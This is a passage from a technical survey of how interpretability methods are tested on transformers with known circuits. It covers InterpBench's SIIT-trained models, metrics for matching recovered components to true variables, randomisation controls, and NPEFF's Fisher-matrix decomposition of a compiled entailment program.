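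SIIT can also produce many different networks from one program. For their comparison of sorting and counting programs, Sun and Toneva used it to train networks with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads, and embedding widths from 32 to 2,048. But training can fail, as it did on 21 of 30 TracrBench programs. In Gupta and colleagues' own experiments, the results for some programs depended heavily on the random seed. Setting the weight on the strictness loss too low reduced SIIA, and setting it too high reduced IIA.

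Many models in the collection share the same circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* counts 84 models based on RASP programs and two versions of the IOI model. One of the 84 is defective, and another 48 have the same circuits as 8 of the others, which leaves 35 distinct circuits. The circuits are also small, with an average of 1.94 heads and MLP blocks according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, and some have only one. Anders and Garriga-Alonso looked through the 17 models available in 2024 and found that some did not work as intended and others had simply memorised a table. They judged five to be the most robust.

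The answer key for a network trained this way is less detailed than for a compiled network. It specifies which head or MLP block holds a variable, but not the variable's direction or encoding there, which are learned during training. This is enough to test circuit discovery. In tests of a sparse autoencoder, its features' values can be compared with the program's variables, but the correct directions aren't known in advance.

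### Checking the answer key

Gupta and colleagues checked the finished networks by measuring each node's effect, the share of input pairs on which swapping that node makes the output wrong. For programs that output a number, they counted any change of 0.05 or more as wrong. Nodes in the circuit should usually have large effects, and nodes outside it should have none.

In most of the SIIT models, every node in the circuit had an effect of 1, and no node outside the circuit had an effect above 0.09 in any SIIT model. The compiled networks showed the same pattern. In the IIT models, however, several nodes outside the circuit had large effects, so a tester who used those networks would have judged interpretability methods against an incorrect circuit.

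The published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small looks much worse by the same measure. Its nodes had an average effect of 0.028, and some nodes outside it had larger effects than some inside. The first MLP block had an effect of 0.999 but was missing from the circuit because the circuit's discoverers had not studied that block. Researchers had been using this circuit as a reference for grading discovery methods.

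But SIIT also swaps values during training, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the check with two other interventions. Mean ablation replaces a node's activations with their average over the dataset, and zero ablation replaces them with zeros. They also mean-ablated all the nodes outside the circuit at once and measured how often the network was still right. The results below are for the five programs that Anders and Garriga-Alonso judged most robust.

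| Program | Largest outside effect, swap | Largest outside effect, mean | Largest outside effect, zero | Accuracy with all outside nodes at their means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| Label tokens rare, common or frequent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 94.9% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 82.9% |
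| Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 88.9% |

Zero ablation found effects outside the circuit in 8 of the 16 main models. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable because it can put a network into a state it never reaches on real inputs. Nodes that supply constants could explain much of the result. In the bracket program, for instance, setting a node to its average does no harm but setting it to zero can ruin every answer, as would happen if later layers relied on a constant from that node. A discovery method that uses zero ablation might then correctly report the node and be penalized for it.

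Constants can't explain the last column, since replacing a node with its average preserves any constant. In the bracket program, no outside node matters when replaced alone, but replacing all of them halves the accuracy. Small shifts from many nodes may be adding up, and programs that output numbers are especially sensitive to this. The x-counting model does better under a looser standard, coming within 0.25 of its original output 84.1% of the time, though an error of 0.25 is large when the correct outputs are fractions between 0 and 1.

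Another possibility is that the unmapped nodes compensate for one another, since the original strictness loss swaps only one of them at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected this and changed the training to include each unmapped node in the swap with a probability of 50%, so that several usually change together. They also combined the three losses into a single update. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later models, many of which ended slightly below 100% on the two intervention accuracies.

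### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared the semi-synthetic models with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. For the x-counting program, they measured the KL divergence between histograms of the models' weights, which is 0 for identical distributions. The SIIT model's divergence from the normally trained one was 0.16, and the compiled network's was 6.87.

Gupta and colleagues also compared how the networks respond to ACDC, an automatic circuit discovery method. They ran it with many thresholds, replaced the nodes it rejected with their average values, and recorded the accuracy each time. If two networks are organised alike, their accuracy should rise and fall at similar thresholds. Averaged over five programs, the correlation with the ordinary network was 0.86 for IIT models, 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for compiled ones. The strictness of SIIT may therefore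 make models slightly less realistic than IIT does, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to conclude much from.

This is good evidence that SIIT models are more realistic than compiled ones, but weaker evidence that they resemble ordinary networks, because two networks can have the same histogram of weights but arrange those weights differently. SIIT models also have unusually small gradients. Gupta and colleagues think that training to 100% on both intervention accuracies may be the cause, and that the small gradients could explain why some gradient-based discovery methods did badly on InterpBench. Small gradients could affect any other method that uses gradients, including the factorisation of Fisher matrices.

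### Putting several programs into one network

Each InterpBench model does one small task. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on them, because the models have too few features to show superposition. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to fix this by training one transformer on several programs whose circuits run through the same MLP blocks. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things.

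They wrote four programs by hand. One checks whether parentheses balance, another checks whether a string has more left parentheses than right ones, a third removes consecutive duplicates, and the fourth removes every repeat of an earlier token. They first trained a separate transformer on each program to check that a transformer could learn it. Then they combined programs into one high-level model and trained a larger transformer to follow it. Each input starts with a token that specifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read that token. The circuits for different tasks share MLP blocks but not attention heads.

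An interchange intervention that swaps the task token can make the network do the parentheses task on a string of letters, for which the parentheses program has no rule. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replace each letter with a random parenthesis before running the program, which gives the program a valid input but presumably makes some of the training answers noisy.

Almost every random string of parentheses is unbalanced, so a network can get about 99% of them right by always answering "no". Swaps between two unbalanced strings would also rarely change the answer, so they would teach the network little about the internal variables. The training set therefore includes many balanced strings and many that fail only one of the program's two tests.

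Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the trained models but ran out of time to check whether the neurons were polysemantic or to try sparse autoencoders on them. They also noted that if an autoencoder doesn't find the expected features, the autoencoder may have failed, or SIIT may not have put the features there. SIIT's accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases because they apply to whole MLP blocks, not the directions inside them. A tester would need to find those directions some other way and intervene on them.

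Another approach is to calculate the weights of a network that holds many circuits. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* gives a mathematical method for compressing many small networks into one large one, and concludes that how many fit depends on their total number of parameters, not neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong, and *Circuits in superposition 2* reworks it. The new construction puts *T* small networks, each *d* neurons wide, into a network of width *D*, where *D* is larger than *d* but smaller than *T* × *d*. For example, a hundred networks of width 4 would have to share fewer than 400 neurons.

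Sharing causes interference, and computing over several layers adds more noise than storing features in superposition. The network has to keep the noise smaller than the signal at every layer, which limits how much it can compute. *Rotations in superposition* builds a network of this kind, in which some circuits switch on when they should be inactive. Unlike those in InterpBench, these networks have many known circuits in overlapping directions, but their weights are calculated rather than learned. The answer key would have to come from the network's actual activations, because a method that reports a supposedly inactive circuit as slightly active may be right.

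*Sparse Transformer* introduces a test network that learns from ordinary text but follows no known program. Exactly *K* neurons are active in each MLP layer on any pass, so the layer's output is a sum of *K* known vectors. A tester can check whether a method recovers those vectors and the inputs on which each one is active, but not whether it labels the neurons correctly, because their meanings are still unknown.

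## Scoring the match between recovered components and true variables

Many interpretability methods are scored on how well their components together reproduce the data. This score is weak evidence that the components are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on vectors generated as sparse sums of 3,200 known directions. One popular kind explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A tester therefore needs a score that compares the recovered components with the known variables. The comparison can use values, directions, connections or the effects of interventions.

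### Comparing values

The simplest score is the purity of a component's top examples, the *k* inputs on which it has its largest coefficients:

$$\mathrm{purity}_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\mathrm{top}_k}\phi(x_i)$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ is 1 if input $x_i$ has a certain property and 0 otherwise. A component with a purity of 1 is tuned to the property. *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (Matena and Raffel, 2023) uses the top 16 examples for language models and the top 128 for a compiled program.

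Purity ignores every input outside the top *k*. Suppose that 20 of 100 tokens are x's, and a component is active on 10 of them and on nothing else. Its top 10 examples are pure, but it misses half the x's. The F1 score catches this by combining precision *P*, the share of the component's active inputs on which the variable is true, with recall *R*, the share of the variable's true inputs on which the component is active:

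$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the example, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If a second component covers the other ten x's, it also gets 0.67, even though the two together recover `is_x` perfectly.

F1 also depends on how common the variable is. A component that is active on every token gets 0.33 for `is_x` here, but it would get 0.95 for a variable that is true of 90% of tokens. The tester must also decide when a component counts as active. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) counts any value above zero as active, so weak and strong activations count equally.

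Correlation needs no such cutoff. For a component's coefficients *c* and a variable's values *v*, it is

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(c,v)}{\sigma_c\,\sigma_v}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A component that never changes can't correlate with anything, so it gets no credit. But correlation only measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Tracr's `selector_width` operation first stores a width *w* as 1/(1 + *w*). If the widths 0 to 9 are equally common, the correlation between the two is −0.81, although each number determines the other exactly. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, gives −1. The score should also ignore the sign, because a component that is high when the variable is low has still found it.

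None of these scores can distinguish variables that have the same values on all the test inputs, such as `tokens:x` and `is_x` in the `frac_prevs` network.

### Comparing directions

In a compiled network, the tester also knows the direction that stores each variable. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues score each true direction $f_i$ by its similarity to the nearest component direction $d_j$:

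$$\mathrm{recovery}(f_i)=\max_j\frac{\langle f_i,d_j\rangle}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

Mean maximum cosine similarity is the average, over all the true directions, of each direction's highest cosine similarity with any recovered component. It doesn't measure when a component is active, so a component with the right direction but the wrong values still scores well. It also can't be used on most semi-synthetic models, because their true directions aren't known in advance.

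Another weakness is that several variables can claim the same component. Suppose a method returns four components for three true variables, with these similarities:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.95** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | **0.90** | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0.10 |

The row maxima, in bold, average (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40)/3 = 0.75. But A and B both match component 1 best, and it may be a blend of the two. In an uncompressed Tracr network, where the variables are at right angles, one component can't have cosines this high with two variables. It can have similarities this high with both if the variables' directions overlap, or if the similarities are correlations between values.

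One-to-one assignment gives each variable its own component. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total, which here pairs A with component 4, B with 1 and C with 3. The average is (0.60 + 0.90 + 0.40)/3 = 0.63. Taking the largest entry first would pair A with component 1 and leave B with component 2, for an average of 0.55.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this kind of assignment in their mean correlation coefficient, which despite its name averages cosines:

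$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathrm{matching}}|\langle f_i,d_j\rangle|$$

All the vectors have length 1, *L* is the number of components, and *N* is the number of true directions. Because the score divides by the smaller of *L* and *N*, extra directions or components can go unmatched without lowering it. A method that returned a single perfect component would therefore score 1. The paper's standard test has 16,384 true directions and 4,096 components, so at least 12,288 directions have no partner, with no effect on the score.

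One-to-one assignment also penalizes splitting a variable across several components, because only one of them gets credit. For example, if the tester lists a ten-valued categorical variable as one entry, nine accurate components may get no credit, so it makes more sense to list its ten directions separately.

### Matching components and covering variables

The share of components that match some variable and the share of variables that some component matches are different numbers, and reports often give only one of them. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between variable *i* and component *j*, and *t* is the lowest similarity that counts as a match, they are

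$$\text{matched components}=\frac{|\{j:\max_i s_{ij}\ge t\}|}{L},\qquad \text{covered variables}=\frac{|\{i:\max_j s_{ij}\ge t\}|}{N}$$

With *t* = 0.8, two of the three variables in the table above are covered, but only one of the four components matches a variable. Conversely, if a method returns 100 copies of `is_x`, every component matches a variable, but only one variable is covered. Similarly, nearly all the components in NPEFF's smaller run on a compiled program were tuned to some property, but many properties on the list had no component.

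Adding components can raise the share of variables covered but never lower it, so a method with a huge dictionary may cover every variable even if most of its components match none. Someone reading the components one by one would want to know what share of them match a variable, while someone looking for a particular variable would want to know what share of the variables are covered.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, which is the number of different variables among the components' best matches, divided by the number of components. In the table, the best matches are A, B, C and A, so uniqueness is 3/4. But uniqueness doesn't depend on how good the matches are, so component 2 counts even though its best match is only 0.30. Even 4,096 random directions would have a uniqueness of about 0.88 in their test, because with 16,384 variables, few would share a best match.

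### Scoring connections and interventions

Circuit discovery methods give each connection, or edge, a score, and keep the edges above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false edges but may also remove true ones. The ROC curve plots the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random true edge $e^+$ outscores a random false edge $e^-$, with ties counting half:

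$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(s(e^+)>s(e^-)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(e^+)=s(e^-)\big)$$

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gupta and colleagues use this score on InterpBench, varying the threshold for some methods and the penalty on circuit size for others.

The area under the ROC curve can be high when true edges are rare, even if most of the top-ranked edges are false. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, of which 5 are true, and a method ranks the true ones 46th to 50th. The area is 1 − 45/995 = 0.95, but 90% of the top 50 edges are false. The tester should therefore also report precision at the threshold a user would choose. Even a perfect area does not show what information passes along the edges.

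Interchange intervention accuracy, which Gupta and colleagues use to check trained networks, can also score a method's components. Over *n* swaps, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1n\sum_{(b,s)}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal M^H,b,s,V^H)=\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal M^L,b,s,\Pi(V^H))\big]$$

The notation is the same as for interchange intervention training, except that $\Pi(V^H)$ is now the component the method proposes for the variable. If swapping the variable changes the program's answer on only 10% of pairs, a component with no effect scores 90%. One remedy is to rescale the score so that this baseline becomes 0, which turns an accuracy of 95% into 0.5. Another is to use only pairs where the answer should change.

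Accuracy also misses changes that are too small to alter the answer. For programs with categorical outputs, Gupta and colleagues use a graded measure of a node's effect:

$$d_V=\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal M,x_b,x_s,V),y_b)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal M(x_b),y_b)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal M(x_s),y_b)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal M(x_b),y_b)}$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input $x_b$. The measure is 0 if swapping node *V* doesn't move the output away from $y_b$, and 1 if it moves the output as far away as running the network on the source input $x_s$ would.

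NPEFF's components are directions in parameter space, so Matena and Raffel move the model's parameters along a component's direction and measure how much its predictions change. They divide the average change on the component's top examples by the average change on random examples. They also compare how sensitive the two groups are in general, because a high ratio could mean only that the top examples are sensitive to any parameter change.

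Interventions can miss a variable that the network stores twice. If either copy is enough to produce the right answer, swapping one may not change the output, even though the method correctly identified both copies.

### What chance alone produces

If a property is true of a share *p* of the inputs, the probability that *k* random inputs all have it is $p^k$. A property true of 90% of inputs is true of all 16 inputs in a random top 16 with probability $0.9^{16}$ = 0.19, and one true of 99% is true of all 128 in a random top 128 with probability $0.99^{128}$ = 0.28. If a method returned 128 components that were no better than random groups, about 24 of them would count as tuned to the first property under the top-16 rule. The absence of a rare property is also a common property, so if only 10% of inputs contain an x, "contains no x" is true of 90%.

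Cosine similarities have a chance level too, and it is much higher in small networks. In the 14-dimensional residual stream of the `frac_prevs` network, the best of 14 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.5 with a given variable, ignoring the sign. In the 100-dimensional test by Korznikov and colleagues, the best of 3,200 random directions typically reaches about 0.34. In *SynthSAEBench*, which has 768 dimensions, the cosine between a true direction and its nearest neighbour among the other true directions averages about 0.15. A similarity of 0.4 would therefore be well above chance in *SynthSAEBench* but no evidence of a match in the `frac_prevs` network.

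### Controls stronger than random groups

Matena and Raffel asked people whether groups of questions had a common theme. On a topic-labelling task, the raters found one in 78% of the groups of top examples and 3% of random groups. On a trivia task, the figures were 90% and 1%. The raters therefore weren't seeing themes everywhere, but this doesn't show that the themes come from the model's computation.

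The top examples of one trivia component are questions about the year in which Stalin, Franco, Shakespeare and Count Basie died. Anyone could form this group without running the model, by grouping questions with similar wording. Clustering the raw inputs produces many such groups, because inputs that resemble each other usually share several properties. Random groups lack this resemblance, so they are too weak a baseline.

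Significance tests don't solve this problem. Matena and Raffel applied one called TCAV, which tests whether a direction associated with a group of examples affects a model's predictions more consistently than directions for random groups do. Every NPEFF component passed, with a *p*-value below 10<sup>−23</sup> for at least one class, but so did every cluster from k-means, an ordinary clustering method.

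Better controls keep more of the original setting and remove only one possible source of a good score.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of inputs | The size of the groups | Resemblance within a group |
| The same method on the inputs alone | Patterns in the inputs | The network |
| Randomised weights | The inputs and the architecture | The learned or compiled computation |
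| Components partly fixed at random | The network and its activations | Some of the method's learning |

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the third control on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. A third version was the model before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, had a language model describe each of 100 sampled features, and scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

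In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues used the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared. This suggests that much of the score comes from patterns in the text, which even a random network preserves.

The features themselves differed, however. Those from randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained network became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies of chess models and one-layer transformers in which trained networks clearly did better. So the description score has some value, but it can't show on its own that a feature comes from learned computation.

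On a known program, the same control can show which variables are hard to find. A randomised `frac_prevs` network still receives the tokens, so a method may well recover `is_x` from it, but its weights are no longer set to compute `frac_prevs`. The tester should compare the original and randomised networks variable by variable, because an average score could come mostly from variables that copy the input. For a compiled network, shuffling the entries of each weight matrix is probably a better control than drawing new ones from a normal distribution, because shuffling preserves the many zeros.

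Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the method instead. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, but fixed either the features' directions or the weights that determine when each feature is active at random values. In a milder version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The results for one kind of autoencoder were as follows.

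| | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject such as Paris without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

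The probing results support this well, but the editing results are less clear. Only the milder version matched full training, and its directions were loosely constrained. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. That is still close to full training, so the loose constraint explains at most part of the result. Across all their models and layers, full training did significantly better in 20 of 30 editing comparisons and 21 of 30 probing comparisons, often by small margins.

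*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternative accounts of the computation and report its uncertainty. Such tests are unusually easy when the program is known. For example, a method that reports sorting variables in both the sorting and the counting networks of Sun and Toneva is probably responding to the task rather than the computation.

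A control can also set an upper limit for the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ordinary classifiers on their synthetic activations using the true labels, and these reached an average F1 of 0.97. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, so the activations contained information that it missed.

### Searching many properties

A tester who compares each component with a long list of properties has many chances to find an accidental match. Suppose ten independent properties are each true of 90% of inputs. If a component's top 16 inputs were chosen at random, each property would be true of all 16 with probability 0.9<sup>16</sup> = 0.185, and at least one of the ten would be with probability 1 − (1 − 0.185)<sup>10</sup> = 0.87.

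The usual Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons, which is 6,400 for 128 components and 50 properties. To keep the chance of any accidental match below 5%, the chance of one in each comparison must be below 0.05/6,400, or about 8 in a million. With the top 16 examples, only properties true of less than 48% of inputs qualify. With the top 128, the limit rises to 91%. This is a strong reason to use more top examples, although the correction still assumes random groups and doesn't account for patterns in the inputs.

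Large dictionaries can also produce accidental matches, because the tester searches many components for one that matches a given variable. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma had 73,728 features. If these were independent noise, the best of them would have a correlation of about 0.3 with any given variable on 200 inputs. Testers can address this by choosing the best component on one set of inputs and scoring it on another, where an accidental match should disappear.

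It is much harder to correct for a list of properties that the tester wrote after seeing the results. Suppose the tester looks at a component's 16 top examples, notices that they all mention an animal, and adds "mentions an animal" to the list. The component is then certain to count as tuned. The length of the list no longer measures the size of the search, because the tester has in effect searched every property they could have noticed. If there are 1,000 such properties, each true of 70% of inputs, then on average 3.3 of them will hold for all 16 inputs in a random sample.

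With a known program, the tester can write the list before running the method, but must decide whether to include combinations of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give 180 ways to require particular values of two of them, such as "is an x and is not in first position". Adding these to the list makes accidental matches more likely. It also turns some cases of splitting into successes, because a component that responds only to x's after the first position would exactly match a listed property that the program never computes. If the tester thinks of a new property only after looking at the components, the fair approach is to report it separately and check it on new inputs.

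## Decomposing per-example Fisher matrices on a compiled entailment program

NPEFF groups a network's inputs by the parameters that matter for them. It computes a Fisher matrix for each input, which describes how the output would respond to small changes in the parameters, and then writes the matrices as sums of shared components. Matena and Raffel tested this on a compiled network that decides whether one short sentence follows from another. In the smaller of two runs, 30 of the 32 components matched a property connected with the program, but most of these matches only show that a component's top examples contain the same word.

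### The per-example Fisher matrix

Let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to label *y* on input *x*. The gradient $g_y=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)$ has one entry per parameter. The per-example Fisher matrix is the average of the products of these entries, weighted by the network's own probabilities:

$$F(x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\,g_y\,g_y^{T}$$

Now move the parameters by a small vector $\delta$. To see how far the output distribution shifts, expand the log probabilities to second order:

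$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx-\delta^{T}\sum_y p_\theta\,g_y-\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}\Big(\sum_y p_\theta\nabla^2\log p_\theta\Big)\delta$$

The first sum is zero. Each term $p_\theta\,g_y$ equals $\nabla p_\theta$, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel. For the second sum, $\nabla^2\log p_\theta=\nabla^2p_\theta/p_\theta-g_yg_y^{T}$. The first part cancels for the same reason, which leaves $-F(x)$. The result is

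$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}F(x)\,\delta$$

With only two labels, the matrix is especially simple. Let *p* be the probability of "entails" and *z* its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients are $(1-p)\nabla z$ and $-p\nabla z$, so

$$F(x)=\big[p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\big]\nabla z\nabla z^{T}=p(1-p)\,\nabla z\nabla z^{T}$$

For example, if *p* is 0.5 and a parameter change raises *z* by 0.1, the predicted divergence is ½ × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125, which matches the exact value to three significant figures.

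The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks to zero as the probability $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A compiled network gives definite answers, but its Fisher matrices can still be nonzero. If it outputs a one-hot code and a softmax turns the code into probabilities, the correct label gets a probability of only 0.73, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.2.

### Splitting the matrices into components

The compiled network has 23.5 million parameters, so a full Fisher matrix would have about 5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> entries. Matena and Raffel instead store it in low-rank form, as a matrix *G* with one row, $\sqrt{p_\theta(y|x)}\,g_y$, for each label. Since $F=G^{T}G$, this loses no information, and with two labels *G* has only 47 million entries. For larger networks, even *G* takes too much storage, so in the first version of the paper they kept only the largest entries of each *G*, such as 65,536 out of about 330 million for one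 language model. They later switched to random projections, which shorten each row while roughly preserving the inner products that the algorithm needs.

They also divide each Fisher matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When they skipped this step, the components described a few outliers, probably because unusual inputs tend to have matrices with very large norms. With two labels, the division removes the factor $p(1-p)$ and the length of $\nabla z$, leaving only its direction.

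NPEFF then looks for *C* components that together reproduce the matrices of all *m* inputs:

$$\min_{W,h}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big\|F_i-\sum_{j=1}^{C}W_{ij}\,h_jh_j^{T}\Big\|_F^2\qquad\text{with every }W_{ij}\ge0$$

Each component *j* has a vector $h_j$, which is a direction among the parameters, and a coefficient $W_{ij}$ on each input. Putting the sum into the formula for the divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac{\alpha_i}{2}\sum_j W_{ij}\,(h_j^{T}\delta)^2$$

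where $\alpha_i$ is the norm of input *i*'s original matrix. A parameter change along $h_j$ should therefore disturb the output mainly on the inputs where component *j* has a large coefficient, unless other components point in similar directions.

The algorithm alternates between two updates. The first changes the coefficients:

$$W_{ij}\leftarrow W_{ij}\,\frac{h_j^{T}F_ih_j}{\sum_k W_{ik}\,(h_j^{T}h_k)^2}$$

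The numerator measures how strongly component *j* is present in the true matrix, and the denominator measures the same thing in the current reconstruction. Suppose $F_i$ comes from the direction (1, 0), the components are $h_1$ = (1, 0) and $h_2$ = (0.6, 0.8), and both coefficients are 0.5. The numerators are 1 and 0.36, and both denominators are 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68. The coefficients become 0.74 and 0.26, then 0.89 and 0.18 after another update, approaching the exact solution of 1 and 0.

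The second update moves each direction a small step, of size $\eta$, down the gradient of the error:

$$h_j\leftarrow h_j+4\eta\sum_i W_{ij}\Big(F_i-\sum_k W_{ik}h_kh_k^{T}\Big)h_j$$

The bracket is the part of input *i*'s matrix that the components do not yet reproduce.

Both *W* and *h* start at random values. Because the first update only multiplies each coefficient, a coefficient that reaches zero stays at zero. Random directions fit the matrices badly, so the first update can set all the coefficients to zero at once. Matena and Raffel avoid this by training only the directions at first, with the coefficients frozen. They have no proof that the procedure converges, but the error did not rise in their runs.

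A diagonal version keeps only the diagonal of each Fisher matrix. The diagonal entries are non-negative, so the problem becomes ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation. This version needs less computation when there are many labels, but it discards all information about pairs of parameters.

The discarded information affects what counts as a component. Take a network with two parameters and $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, so that $\nabla z$ is simply the input. After normalisation, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have the matrices

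$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The third input uses both parameters, but no non-negative weighted sum of the first two matrices equals the third input's matrix, because the first two are diagonal and the third is not. The best such sum gives each a coefficient of ½ and misses half of the squared norm. A separate component for the combination would fit perfectly. The diagonal version keeps only (½, ½) for the third input, which is exactly a weighted sum of the first two inputs' diagonals.

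On a task with two labels, the low-rank version can benefit from using components for combinations of mechanisms, even if it has already found each mechanism. Matena and Raffel ran this version on the compiled network and noted that many components were tuned to combinations of simpler properties. Having two labels also makes the full Fisher matrix equivalent, after normalisation, to the gradient for a single label, so the entailment test can't show whether using the network's whole output distribution helps.

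### The entailment program

The test is in the first version of the paper, from October 2023. Matena and Raffel published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Its main text omits the compiled network and tests only language models. Its appendices on the algorithm, running times, larger models, component counts and random seeds also omit the compiled network.

Each input is a beginning-of-sequence token followed by six words, Q1 S1 O1 Q2 S2 O2. The first three words are a premise and the last three are a hypothesis. Each Q is "All" or "Some", each S is a subject and each O is an object. The verb is always the same, so the input omits it. Subjects and objects come from the same 23 kinds of building in the hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The network should answer "entails" if the hypothesis follows from the premise and "neutral"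 otherwise.

One of the paper's examples, in readable form, is "All cows eat grass. Some bovines eat plants." The RASP program processes it in four steps.

1. It copies every token three positions to the right, so that each word of the premise lands on the matching word of the hypothesis.
2. At every position, it tests whether the premise's word is the same as the hypothesis's word or a subtype of it, and also tests the reverse.
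3. It moves the results for the subjects one position to the right, to the last position. It also moves there whether each quantifier is "All" or "Some". The result for the objects is there already.
4. It combines these results into a label at the last position.

After the second step, the three positions of the hypothesis hold the following values.

| | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
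| Hypothesis word | Some | bovines | plants |
| Premise word | All | cows | grass |
| Premise word is a subtype | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hypothesis word is a subtype | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtype test determines whether word *a* is a subtype of word *b*. For each of the 23 items *t*, it checks whether *a* is *t* and whether *b* is one of *t*'s supertypes, and combines the two answers with "and". It then joins the 23 results with "or". The test also passes when *a* and *b* are the same.

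The program answers "entails" only if O1 is a subtype of O2, where "subtype" includes equality. It also requires one of three combinations of quantifiers and subjects:

| Q1, Q2 | Required relation between the subjects |
|---|---|
| All, All | S2 is a subtype of S1 |
| Some, Some | S1 is a subtype of S2 |
| All, Some | S2 is a subtype of S1 |

"Some" followed by "All" never gives "entails". The list of true variables for this program is therefore as follows.

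| Variable | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `prem_aligned` | The word three positions back |
| Item indicators | Whether a word is a particular item, for each of the 23 |
| Supertype checks | Whether a word is a supertype of a particular item |
| `is_prem_subtype_of_hypo`, `is_hypo_subtype_of_prem` | The two comparisons at each position |
| `is_s1_subtype_of_s2`, `is_s2_subtype_of_s1`, `is_o1_subtype_of_o2` | The comparisons at the last position |
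| `is_all`, `is_some` | Which quantifier a token is, if any |
| `is_all_q1`, `is_some_q1`, `is_all_q2`, `is_some_q2` | The same information, moved to the last position |
| Rule results and `label` | Whether each rule applies, and the answer |

The program also has four selectors, which move values by one, two, three and five positions.

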